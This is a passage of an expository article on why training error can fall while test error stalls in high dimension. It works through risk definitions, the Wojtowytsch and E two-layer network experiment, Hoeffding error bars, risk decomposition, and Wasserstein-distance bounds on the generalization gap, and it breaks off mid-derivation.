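# Why training error can fall while test error does not in high dimension: sample size, Wasserstein distance and parameter counts

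## The two risks and an experiment in which they part

In supervised learning, a program fits a function to a set of examples, each of which pairs an input, usually a list of numbers, with an output. The purpose is to predict outputs for inputs that are not in the set. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of someone who tastes six coffees, scores the quality of each, notes features such as acidity, price and roast level, and wants to predict the score of a seventh coffee without tasting it. A function that reproduces all six scores exactly may still predict the seventh score badly.

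Training error is a network's error on the examples it was trained on, and test error is its error on fresh inputs. The two often fall together, but sometimes the training error keeps falling while the test error stalls or climbs. This happens more readily when the inputs have many coordinates. Stephan Wojtowytsch and Weinan E observed both outcomes in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2020). With 20,000 examples, their networks' training and test errors stayed close. With 4,000 examples, 250 coordinates per input and a difficult target function, the training error dropped quickly while the test error rose.

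### Risks, gap and overfitting

Let $n$ be the number of training points and $d$ the number of input coordinates. The training points $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ come independently from the data distribution, which will also produce the new cases. Squared loss charges a function $f$ the amount $(f(x)-y)^2$ for its prediction at $x$. The *population risk* is the expected charge on a new draw, and the *empirical risk* is the average charge on the training points:

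$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big],\qquad \hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 .$$

The training error is also called the empirical risk. The population risk can't be computed in practice because the data distribution is unknown, but the test error, the average loss on points not used in training, estimates it. The *gap* is $R(f)-\hat R_n(f)$, the population risk minus the training error for the same trained $f$. Papers differ on what "generalization error" means. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the population risk, while *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) uses it for the gap.

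The lowest population risk can be above zero. For example, two tasters can score the same coffee differently, and then no function of its features can predict both scores. *Excess risk* is a predictor's population risk minus the lowest that any predictor could reach. Under squared loss, the best predictor returns the average output for each input, and the excess risk of $f$ is the mean squared distance between $f$ and that predictor. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates trained networks by their excess risk, multiplied by a factor of one half that many authors add for convenience.

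We can work out all of these by hand in a model with one parameter. Let $x$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and let $y$ be $1.5x$ plus an error of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, again with equal chance. The model is $f(x)=ax$, and the training set is the single point $x=1$, $y=2$. The empirical risk is then $(a-2)^2$ and the population risk is $(a-1.5)^2+0.25$.

*Gradient descent* lowers the empirical risk by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction of steepest decrease. At $a=0$ the slope of $(a-2)^2$ is $-4$, so a step size of 0.1 moves $a$ to 0.4. The next step moves it to 0.72, and every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2. After six steps $a$ is about 1.48 and the population risk is close to its minimum, but $a$ keeps moving towards 2 because the slope depends only on the training point.

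| $a$ | Empirical risk | Population risk | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Between $a=1.5$ and $a=2$ the model is *overfitting*, meaning that it lowers the empirical risk by fitting a chance feature of the sample (here the error of $+0.5$ in the one label) while the population risk stays the same or rises. At $a=2$ it *interpolates*: it fits every training point exactly, so the empirical risk is zero.

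The gap between the two risks can grow without overfitting in this sense. If the empirical risk falls from 1 to 0.1 while the population risk falls from 1 to 0.5, the gap grows to 0.4, but the model has still improved. Interpolation can also do damage when the labels have no noise. E and colleagues recall Runge's classical example, in which high-degree polynomials interpolate exact values of $1/(1+25x^2)$ at equally spaced points between $-1$ and 1. With eleven points, the polynomial has zero error at each point, but near the ends of the interval it rises to almost 2 where the true value is about 0.04.

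If someone chooses a predictor before seeing the sample, its empirical risk is an ordinary sample average, whose expected value is the population risk and whose variance is the variance of the loss divided by $n$. The typical gap between the two risks therefore shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, which does not depend on the dimension $d$. This argument fails for a trained model because the fitted function depends on the same points that enter the average. E and colleagues warn that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate need not hold after training, and they count controlling the gap among the hardest problems in machine learning.

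### The network and the functions it suits

Wojtowytsch and E trained two-layer networks with $m$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max\{z,0\}.$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the $d$ coordinates, adds a constant $b_i$, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by $a_i$. The function $\sigma$ is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. A neuron has $d$ weights in $w_i$ plus the two numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$, so the network has $m(d+2)$ parameters. The factor $1/m$ makes the output an average over neurons. Under this *mean-field scaling*, the neurons have to move a long way during training before the output changes much.

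Three neurons can form a tent function in one dimension. The sum $\sigma(x+1)-2\sigma(x)+\sigma(x-1)$ rises from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$, returns to 0 at $x=1$, and is flat elsewhere. The tent can also illustrate two ways to measure how well-behaved a function is.

A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest change in its output per unit of distance between inputs. The tent's Lipschitz constant is 1, the steepness of its sides. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point has no finite Lipschitz constant.

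The *Barron norm* measures how much total weight a two-layer network needs to represent the function. For a given network, the total is the sum of $|a_i|(|w_i|+|b_i|)$ over the neurons, divided by $m$. The tent is written as a plain sum, without the factor $1/m$, so its three terms of 2 give a total of 6. Networks that represent the same function can have different totals, since adding and subtracting $100\,\sigma(x)$ leaves the tent unchanged but raises the total by 200. The Barron norm is the smallest total over all networks that represent the function, including infinitely wide ones, and for the tent it is at most 6. A *Barron function* is one whose norm is finite. *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (2019) names the space of these functions after Andrew Barron, although its norm differs from the one in Barron's own papers.

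Total weight matters for new inputs because large terms that cancel at the training points may not cancel elsewhere. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*, describe a network with very large coefficients that still matches moderate values at the training points. Its output at those points is a small difference between two huge sums. At other inputs the difference can be much larger, so the prediction can be far off.

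Every Barron function is Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than its Barron norm. Some Lipschitz functions are not Barron functions, and Wojtowytsch and E built their experiment on this difference. The Euclidean length of $x$ is a Barron function because it equals, up to a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$, the average output of neurons that point equally in all directions. The distance from any other fixed point is also a Barron function, by the same argument with shifted $b_i$. The coordinate maximum, $\max\{x_1,\dots,x_d\}$, is Lipschitz with constant 1 but is not a Barron function when $d \ge 3$.

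The reason is that a single neuron has its kink along a whole hyperplane, which has no edge. The maximum of three coordinates instead has kinks where the two largest coordinates tie, and these kinks end at the line where all three are equal. E and Wojtowytsch prove that a two-layer ReLU network of finite Barron norm cannot produce kinks that end like this, however wide it is. Such a network can represent the maximum of two coordinates, since $\max\{x_1,x_2\}=x_1+\sigma(x_2-x_1)$. A deeper network can also represent the maximum of three, by taking the maximum of pairs and then the maximum of the results.

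A two-layer network can still approximate the maximum of many input coordinates as closely as one likes, but the weights it needs grow without limit as the approximation improves. For a Barron function the weights stay bounded, and the root-mean-square error of the best $m$-neuron network shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$ in any dimension.

### Twenty thousand points and four thousand

In the main runs, Wojtowytsch and E used $m=1{,}500$ neurons with Gaussian random starting weights. They drew inputs uniformly from the cube with coordinates between $-1$ and 1. They trained on $n=20{,}000$ points and estimated the population risk on another 100,000.

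Wojtowytsch and E used two targets, a difference of Euclidean distances, which is a Barron function, and a difference of coordinate maxima, which is Lipschitz but not Barron. The labels were exact values of the target, so the lowest possible population risk was zero and excess risk equals population risk. They also kept the targets comparable across dimensions, with an estimated mean within 0.013 of zero and an estimated variance between 1 and 1.09. A network that output zero everywhere would therefore have a mean squared error of about 1.

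With 20,000 points, the empirical and population risks stayed close throughout training in every dimension tried. For the Barron target, both fell at about the same rate in every dimension, roughly like $t^{-\gamma}$ in training time $t$, with $\gamma$ at least 1.5. At $\gamma=1.5$, training ten times as long cuts the risk by a factor of about 32. The risk and the network's Barron norm both changed quickly until about $t=7$. After that, the norm hardly changed and the risk fell gradually.

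For the non-Barron target, both risks fell more slowly in higher dimensions. The paper's main theorem is about this slowness, and *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (Na and Yang, 2025) has since extended the theorem to smoother targets. The network did about as poorly on its training points as on new ones, so the slowness did not create a gap between the two risks.

Wojtowytsch and E then trained the same networks on the same problems with only 4,000 points. In dimension 30 little changed. In dimension 250, with the non-Barron target, the empirical risk fell very quickly while the population risk rose. For that target, the four combinations look like this:

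| | $d=30$ | $d=250$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n=20{,}000$ | The two risks stay close | The two risks stay close, and both fall slowly |
| $n=4{,}000$ | Much as with 20,000 points | Empirical risk falls fast, population risk rises |

An appreciable gap between training and test error appeared only with 4,000 points in 250 dimensions. Using 4,000 points did no visible harm in 30 dimensions, and there was no appreciable gap in 250 dimensions with 20,000 points. The labels had no noise, so the network must have fitted accidental patterns in the positions of the 4,000 points.

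The network's output starts close to zero everywhere, with a mean squared error near 1 on new inputs. If the population risk rose from the start, as the paper's wording suggests, training left the network worse on new inputs than always predicting zero.

The 4,000-point result is the most interesting cell of the table, but the paper describes it in only a few lines of text, with no figure. It gives no final values for either risk, no number of repetitions and no time at which the curves separated. That time matters more than it might have seemed in 2020. Montanari and Urbani analysed a similar averaged network with noisy labels and found that the gap is negligible early in training and becomes large only late, so the same run can show little overfitting or a lot, depending on when someone stops it.

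### Two proposed reasons

Wojtowytsch and E find it unsurprising that training error falls in dimension 250 while test error does not, and they attribute this to the position of the sample and the size of the network.

The explanation based on where the training points lie uses the *empirical measure*, the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each training point. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. For example, a sample with a single point at 0 is at Wasserstein distance 1/2 from the uniform distribution on the interval from $-1$ to 1, and a sample with points at $-1/2$ and $1/2$ is at distance 1/4. Wojtowytsch and E note that in the cube, the distance between the sample and the uniform distribution increases with $d$. The training points then represent the cube less well, so a low average error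 on them guarantees less about the error elsewhere in the cube.

The explanation based on network size is that the number of trainable parameters, $m(d+2)$, also grows with $d$, which makes it easier to fit $n$ given values. With 1,500 neurons, the network has 48,000 parameters in dimension 30 and 378,000 in dimension 250.

The Wasserstein distance and the parameter count both grow with dimension, but Wojtowytsch and E do not measure whether either growth causes the split between training and test error. They report no Wasserstein distance for their samples and no run that changes the width at a fixed dimension. Going from 30 to 250 coordinates raises both quantities together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Neither explanation mentions the target function, and both would apply equally to the Barron function in dimension 250, with the same kind of sample and the same network,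 yet the split they describe is for the coordinate maxima.

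## Measuring the gap before explaining it

Anyone testing either explanation on their own network first needs to know how large the gap is and how reliable that measurement is. The training error is known once training ends, so all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the population risk, which has to be estimated from data not used in training.

### The error bar of a test estimate

If a trained network $f$ is held fixed and evaluated on $N$ test points drawn independently from the data distribution, the loss $Z_j$ on each point has expected value $R(f)$, and so does the average loss. The training error lacks this property. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives every input the label of the closest training point. Each training point is its own closest point, so the training error is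 zero however badly the rule does on new inputs.

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the test average can stray from $R(f)$ when every loss lies between 0 and 1. The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. Apply it to the exponential of the summed deviations, for any $\lambda>0$:

$$P\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N Z_j-R(f)\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le e^{-\lambda N\varepsilon}\prod_{j=1}^N \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda (Z_j-R(f))}\le e^{-\lambda N\varepsilon+N\lambda^2/8}.$$

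The product appears because the losses are independent. The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which says that each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for a variable confined to an interval of length 1. The choice $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side smallest and turns it into $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Deviations in the other direction obey the same bound, so the total probability is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the error bar

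$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\delta=0.05$ and $\ln(2/\delta)=\ln 40\approx3.69$. The error bar is $\pm0.0043$ with 100,000 test points and $\pm0.043$ with 1,000. It does not depend on the dimension of the inputs.

Squared loss can exceed 1, and for a loss between 0 and $B$ the bar is $B$ times as wide, which can make it useless. In the experiment of Wojtowytsch and E, the target built from coordinate maxima reaches about 17.8 at one corner of the 250-dimensional cube, so a network that outputs zero has a squared error of about 318 there. Hoeffding's bar with 100,000 test points is then about $\pm1.4$, although the mean loss is only about 1. Such corners almost never turn up in a random sample, but Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give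 a better bar based on the variance. For losses in $[0,1]$ and large samples, its width is close to Hoeffding's times twice the standard deviation of the loss, so a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a bar about a fifth as wide as Hoeffding's.

The usual estimate of uncertainty in the test error is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the test losses divided by $\sqrt N$. If the zero network's errors are roughly Gaussian with variance 1, their squares have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Two standard errors are then about 0.009 with 100,000 test points and 0.09 with 1,000. This estimate is too small when a few rare inputs have very large losses, which can happen in a network with large weights that cancel each other.

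These bars describe one trained network. They don't include how much the result would change with another draw of 4,000 training points or other starting weights. Measuring that requires repeated training. In a synthetic experiment, we can also generate as many test points as we need, but someone with only 4,000 examples who sets aside 1,000 for testing has to train on the other 3,000.

### Fixed functions and trained functions

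The same formula gives the dimension-free $n^{-1/2}$ rate for the average over the $n$ training points. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that this holds only for a function that does not depend on those points.

The derivation fails after training for two reasons. The losses on the training points are no longer independent, because they all involve a function fitted to all the points, and their expected value is no longer the population risk. A lookup table is an extreme example. It stores the 4,000 training pairs, returns the stored label for a stored input, and returns zero for any other input, so its training error is zero. A new point from the cube practically never matches a stored one, so the table's population risk is about 1, the same as for the zero network. The gap is still about 1 with 20 million training points.

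A guarantee for the trained function needs a bound that covers every function training might return. Call this set $\mathcal F$. Since the trained $f$ is somewhere in $\mathcal F$,

$$|R(f)-\hat R_n(f)|\le\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}|R(g)-\hat R_n(g)|.$$

If $\mathcal F$ is a list of $K$ functions written down in advance, the chance that training error and expected error differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of them is at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, the sum of the $K$ individual bounds. The error bar becomes $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 4,000 training points and a loss between 0 and 1, it is 0.021 for a single function and 0.036 for a thousand, so choosing from a short list adds little to the error bar.

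A network can represent infinitely many functions, so the bound depends on how rich the set $\mathcal F$ of those functions is. If $\mathcal F$ contains all lookup tables, the supremum never shrinks as the sample grows. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to a trained function leaves out the condition that $\mathcal F$ be simple. One can restrict $\mathcal F$ by limiting the size of the weights, or let it contain all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, which leads to the Wasserstein distance.

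Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, bound the difference between a trained network's expected loss and its average loss on $n$ points. If those points are independent of the training data, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Without that independence, it shrinks only like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for a network with one output, provided $d$ is at least 4.

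For $d=250$, going from 4,000 to 20,000 points divides the $n^{-1/2}$ bound by 2.2 but lowers the $n^{-1/d}$ bound by only 0.6%. The second bound is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual gap between training and test error can shrink much faster, as it evidently did between those two sample sizes in the Wojtowytsch and E experiment.

"Dimension-free" also refers only to the power of $n$. The constants in front grow with the input dimension, because the loss has no fixed upper limit and the proof bounds its range using the size of the weights. When both layers train at a constant step size, the constant can grow without limit as training continues.

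Nguwi and Privault checked the rate for independent data in 100 dimensions, with 1,000 neurons and between 250 and 5,000 points. On logarithmic axes, the average error fell with a slope of $-0.51$ when they trained only the inner layer and $-0.54$ when they trained both, close to the predicted $-1/2$. They did not plot the dimension-dependent bound, which they say is not sharp. The simulation therefore supports the error bar of a test estimate but does not show how fast the gap on training data shrinks. Their theorems assume a smooth activation and a loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, so the results do not directly cover ReLU networks trained with squared loss.

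High dimension can make the gap between training and test error large, but it does not make the gap slow to measure on data not used in training. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (Makridakis, 2026) notes, for networks that learn a function from random samples, that the network is a fixed function once the training set is given, and that the error of the validation estimate shrinks at a rate that does not depend on $d$.

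### What the excess risk consists of

A high test error can have several sources, only some of which involve the sample. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $f_{\mathcal F}$ the network in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest population risk, and $\hat f_n$ the network in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest training error. For the network $f$ that training actually returns,

$$R(f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F})-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(f)-R(\hat f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

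*Approximation error* is the error of the best network of the chosen kind. *Estimation error* comes from choosing a network using the sample instead of the whole distribution. *Optimization error* comes from stopping somewhere other than the minimum of the training error. A larger network lowers the approximation error and, as *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) notes, often raises the estimation error. With a fixed amount of computation, it can also raise the optimization error.

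The irreducible noise $R(f^*)$ underlies all three. For squared loss, it is the variance of the output given the input, averaged over inputs, as the proof in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) shows. It was 0.25 in the one-parameter model above and is zero in the Wojtowytsch and E experiment.

The optimization term can be negative. In the one-parameter model, the training error is lowest at $a=2$, where the estimation error is 0.25. Stopping early at $a=1.5$ lowers the excess risk from 0.25 to zero, so the optimization error is $-0.25$. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the negative sign by measuring optimization error on the training set, as $\hat R_n(f)-\hat R_n(\hat f_n)$. The excess risk is then at most the approximation error, plus this optimization error, plus twice the supremum from the uniform bound. The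 supremum is doubled because the argument replaces population risk with training error twice, once for the trained network and once for the network it is compared with.

"Generalization error" can mean the population risk or the gap. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses it for a third quantity, $R(f)-R(f_{\mathcal F})$, the sum of the estimation and optimization errors.

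### Reading the two curves

Plotting training and test error against training time narrows down the causes, though it rarely leaves just one.

| Training error | Test error | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls with it | Healthy learning so far, or a test set that overlaps with the training set |
| Stays high | Stays high | Slow training, a network that cannot represent the target, or noisy labels |
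| Falls | Stays flat | Overfitting, a test error already at the noise level, or test data from another distribution |
| Falls | Turns upward | Overfitting to noise or to the positions of the points, or test data from another distribution |

When both curves stay high and close together, more data of the same kind will probably not help much. Wojtowytsch and E saw this in a side experiment whose target was a single ReLU neuron. They compared a two-layer network with a *random feature model*, which has the same form but keeps $w_i$ and $b_i$ at their random starting values and trains only the $a_i$. In higher dimensions the random feature model learned much more slowly. Its training error, estimated from 10,000 points, stayed close to its test error, estimated from 50,000, so they did not attribute the slow learning to overfitting. The curves alone don't show whether such a model needs more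 training time or more neurons.

A flat test curve is harder to interpret. It is harmless if it lies at the noise level, since no predictor can go lower. It may also be falling too slowly to detect with the test set. Evaluating successive versions of the network on the same test points makes a slow decline easier to detect, because much of the sampling error is common to both versions and cancels in the difference.

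When test error turns upward, slow learning cannot be the whole explanation, because the network is getting worse on new data while it improves on the training data. The test error can come down again later, and some networks fit noisy labels exactly with little harm. In the run with 4,000 points in 250 dimensions, neither label noise nor a change of distribution can explain the rise, because the labels were exact and the training and test points came from the same cube. The remaining explanation is that the sample was too small for the target and the network was flexible enough to keep fitting it while its error grew elsewhere.

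### Common mistakes

A test set no longer gives an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error once someone has used it to choose that classifier. Suppose that twenty classifiers all have a true error rate of 30% and make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 test points, the lowest measured error rate among them will be about 27%. Seldin stresses that calling a set a "test set" doesn't prevent this bias, and that even comparing a neural network with another method on it and keeping the winner biases the winner's score. Stopping training where the test error is lowest introduces the same kind of bias. The remedy is to make all such choices on a third set, the *validation set*, and to leave the test set unused until the end.

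In practice, reusing a test set can do less damage than the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new test sets for heavily used benchmarks, newer models still beat older ones. Similar models make similar mistakes, so trying twenty of them gives fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky score.

Leakage occurs when information about the test points reaches the training process, and it makes the gap look too small. If two tasters score the same coffee and one score lands in each set, a model can do well by recognising the coffee, so all the scores for a coffee have to go into the same set. Seldin recommends shuffling the data before splitting, since files are often ordered, but not when the order matters. For product reviews collected over time, training on the earlier ones and testing on the later ones shows how well the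 model performs as the data change.

Differences in normalization can create a gap between training and test loss even when the fit is equally good on both. In their theorem, Wojtowytsch and E define the training loss with a factor $1/(2n)$, but the formula in their numerical section has only $1/2$ in front of a sum over the points. Taken literally, this sum over 20,000 points is 20,000 times the average, and with 4,000 points it would be a fifth as large for an equally good fit. Their curves for the two risks lie close together, so they presumably plotted averages. The factor of one half also matters, because with it a network that outputs zero has a loss near 0.5 instead of 1. Nguwi and Privault include a penalty on large weights in the loss they train on, but leave it out when they measure the gap. Subtracting a training loss with the penalty from a test loss without it would make the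 gap too small.

Finally, the gap is not the excess risk. Their definitions give

$$\text{excess risk}=\text{gap}+\text{training error}-\text{noise}.$$

In the Wojtowytsch and E experiment, a network that outputs zero everywhere has almost no gap, but its excess risk is about 1. A change that shrinks the gap may therefore have only raised the training error. In the one-parameter model at $a=2$, the gap is 0.5 and the excess risk is 0.25, because half of the gap is noise that no predictor could remove.

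## Bounding the gap by the Wasserstein distance

Wojtowytsch and E name the growing Wasserstein distance between the sample and the cube as one cause of the gap between training and test error in 250 dimensions. The distance bounds this gap only together with the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so testing the explanation requires knowing both.

### Transport plans and duality

Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two distributions on the same space. A *transport plan* $\gamma$ from $\mu$ to $\nu$ is a joint distribution of pairs $(x,y)$ in which $x$ has distribution $\mu$ and $y$ has distribution $\nu$. It specifies how much mass goes from each $x$ to each $y$, and its cost is the average distance travelled. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

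$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\gamma}\int |x-y|\,d\gamma(x,y).$$

*Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) traces the problem to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to fill a ditch from a pile of sand with the least carrying. Monge required all the sand at one place to go to a single destination. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich also allowed plans that split it. This matters for a sample because the weight $1/n$ at each training point has to spread over a whole region of the cube.

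In one dimension, $W_1$ is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*). For the single point at 0 and the uniform distribution from $-1$ to 1, this area consists of two triangles of area 1/4 each, so the distance is 1/2.

Any transport plan gives an upper bound on $W_1$. Lower bounds come from functions whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If $g$ is such a function and $\gamma$ is any plan, then

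$$\int g\,d\mu-\int g\,d\nu=\int \big(g(x)-g(y)\big)\,d\gamma(x,y)\le\int|x-y|\,d\gamma(x,y).$$

The left-hand side does not involve the plan, so it is at most the cost of the cheapest one. *Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality* is the theorem that the best choice of $g$ closes the difference completely:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(g)\le1}\Big(\int g\,d\mu-\int g\,d\nu\Big).$$

To prove the harder direction, Chewi and colleagues start from a general duality theorem for transport, by which $W_1$ is the largest value of $\int h\,d\mu+\int g\,d\nu$ over all pairs of functions with $h(x)+g(y)\le|x-y|$. For a given $h$, the best choice is the largest allowed $g$, which is $g(y)=\inf_x\{|x-y|-h(x)\}$. This $g$ is an infimum of functions with Lipschitz constant 1, so its own constant is at most 1. With this $g$ fixed, the largest allowed $h$ is therefore $-g$. The sum becomes $\int g\,d\nu-\int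 g\,d\mu$, the difference of two integrals of a single Lipschitz function.

In the one-dimensional example, take $g(x)=|x|$. Its average under the uniform distribution is 1/2 and its value at the sample point is 0, so the difference is 1/2. The average distance moved when all the mass goes to 0 is also 1/2, so neither the plan nor the function can be improved.

### From the distance to the gap

Let $P$ be the distribution of the inputs and $P_n$ the empirical measure of the training inputs. With exact labels from a target $f^*$, the loss of a trained network $f$ at the input $x$ is $\ell(x)=(f(x)-f^*(x))^2$, and the two risks are its averages under $P$ and $P_n$. If $\ell$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $\ell/L$ has Lipschitz constant 1, and duality gives

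$$R(f)-\hat R_n(f)=\int \ell\,dP-\int \ell\,dP_n=L\Big(\int\frac{\ell}{L}\,dP-\int\frac{\ell}{L}\,dP_n\Big)\le L\,W_1(P,P_n).$$

The argument from Hoeffding's inequality failed because the trained network depends on the training points. The Wasserstein bound holds despite this dependence, because the supremum in the duality formula is over every function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, including those chosen after seeing the sample. But this means the bound has to allow for the worst of these functions.

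One function with a large gap is the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point. It has Lipschitz constant 1 by the triangle inequality, and it is zero at every training point. If a network's loss were $L$ times this function, the training error would be zero and the gap would be $L$ times the average distance from a new input to the nearest training point. We cannot rule out this case from the value of $L$ alone.

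### The constant for squared loss

Let $e=f-f^*$ be the network's error before squaring, let $M$ be the largest value of $|e|$ on the cube, and let $L_f$ and $L_*$ be the Lipschitz constants of the network and the target. The error $e$ then has Lipschitz constant at most $L_f+L_*$. Factoring the difference of two squares gives

$$|e(x)^2-e(x')^2|=|e(x)+e(x')|\,|e(x)-e(x')|\le 2M(L_f+L_*)\,|x-x'|.$$

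The gap is therefore at most $2M(L_f+L_*)\,W_1(P,P_n)$, or half that if the loss includes a factor of one half. If the network's weights grow during training, $L_f$ can increase, which loosens the bound even though the sample has not changed.

With noisy labels, a data point is a pair $(x,y)$, so $W_1$ compares distributions of pairs in $d+1$ dimensions. The same factoring gives the constant $2M\sqrt{1+L_f^2}$, where $M$ now bounds $|f(x)-y|$.

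The one-parameter model from the beginning shows how loose the bound can be. Its training set is the single pair $(1,2)$, and the data distribution puts equal weight on the pairs $(1,2)$, $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Only one transport plan exists, because all the mass has to go to $(1,2)$. The distances to $(1,2)$ are 0, 1, $\sqrt{13}$ and $\sqrt{20}$, so $W_1\approx2.27$. At $a=2$ the losses on the four pairs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between them. The bound on the gap is therefore 2.27, while the true gap is 0.5. The general formula, with $M=1$ and $L_f=2$, gives a constant of 4.47 instead of 1 and a bound of about 10.

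For the experiment of Wojtowytsch and E, the target's part of the constant follows from its formula. With $a_i=2i/d-1$, the Barron target and the non-Barron target are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac32}\,\big(|x-a|-|x+a|\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac d\pi}\,\Big(\max_i(x_i-a_i)-\max_i(-x_i-a_i)\Big).$$

Wojtowytsch and E bound the Lipschitz constants of both the difference of distances and the difference of maxima by $\sqrt{6d}$, which is 38.7 in dimension 250. The exact constants in the Euclidean norm are smaller. The difference of distances is steepest on the line segment between $a$ and $-a$, where its slope is $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ in every dimension. The difference of maxima is steepest where the first coordinate attains both maxima, as it does near the centre of the cube, and its slope there is $2\sqrt{d/\pi}$, which is 6.2 in dimension 30 and 17.8 in dimension 250.

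### A lower bound for any n points

*Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) uses a short volume argument to show how small $W_1$ can be. For any $n$ points in the unit cube, let $\omega_d$ be the volume of the unit ball in the norm used to measure distances.

Put a ball of radius $r$ around each point. Together the balls have volume at most $n\omega_d r^d$, so at least $1-n\omega_d r^d$ of the cube's mass lies outside them. All the mass of the sample sits at the centres of the balls, so any transport plan moves the outside mass by at least $r$. This gives, for every $r>0$,

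$$W_1(P,P_n)\ge r\,\big(1-n\omega_d r^d\big).$$

A small radius guarantees only a short journey, and a large one guarantees it for little of the mass. The derivative with respect to $r$ is $1-(d+1)n\omega_d r^d$, which is zero at $r=[(d+1)\,n\,\omega_d]^{-1/d}$. At this radius, the balls cover at most $1/(d+1)$ of the cube, and the bound becomes

$$W_1(P,P_n)\ge\frac{d}{d+1}\,\big[(d+1)\,\omega_d\big]^{-1/d}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

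E and Wojtowytsch write the radius as $\varepsilon n^{-1/d}$ and take the supremum over $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. In dimensions 30 and 250, the best values of $\varepsilon$ for the Euclidean norm are about 1.28 and 3.79, respectively. Both are outside that range, but the argument works for every positive radius, so the formula still holds.

The proof does not require the points to be random or equally weighted, so the same bound holds for a regular grid or an optimised design. For a single point in the unit interval, the formula gives a lower bound of 1/8, and the smallest possible distance is 1/4, attained at the midpoint.

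The volume of the Euclidean unit ball, $\omega_d = \pi^{d/2}/\Gamma(d/2+1)$, shrinks so quickly with dimension that $\omega_d^{-1/d}$ grows like $0.24\sqrt d$. The lower bound therefore grows in proportion to the cube's diameter, $\sqrt d$, as long as $n^{-1/d}$ stays close to 1.

Chewi and colleagues prove a bound with the same power of $n$ as the ball argument by cutting the cube into $2n$ small cubes, of which at least $n$ contain no sample point. Their constant is $1/(108d)$. In high dimension, the constant can matter far more than the rate. For 4,000 points in the cube from $-1$ to 1 in dimension 250, their bound guarantees a distance of at least 0.00007, while the ball argument guarantees at least 7.3.

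### An upper bound by repeated halving

To bound the Wasserstein distance from above, it is enough to find one good transport plan. Chewi and colleagues build one by cutting the unit cube into smaller and smaller cubes. Without any cutting, the plan moves mass a distance of at most $\sqrt d$, the diameter of the unit cube.

Now halve every side, which makes $2^d$ cubes of diameter $\sqrt d/2$. Within each small cube, match as much of the sample's mass as possible with the mass of the uniform distribution. This mass travels at most $\sqrt d/2$. Some small cubes hold too many sample points and others too few, and only the surplus has to travel further, by up to $\sqrt d$. Repeating the cut $J$ times gives

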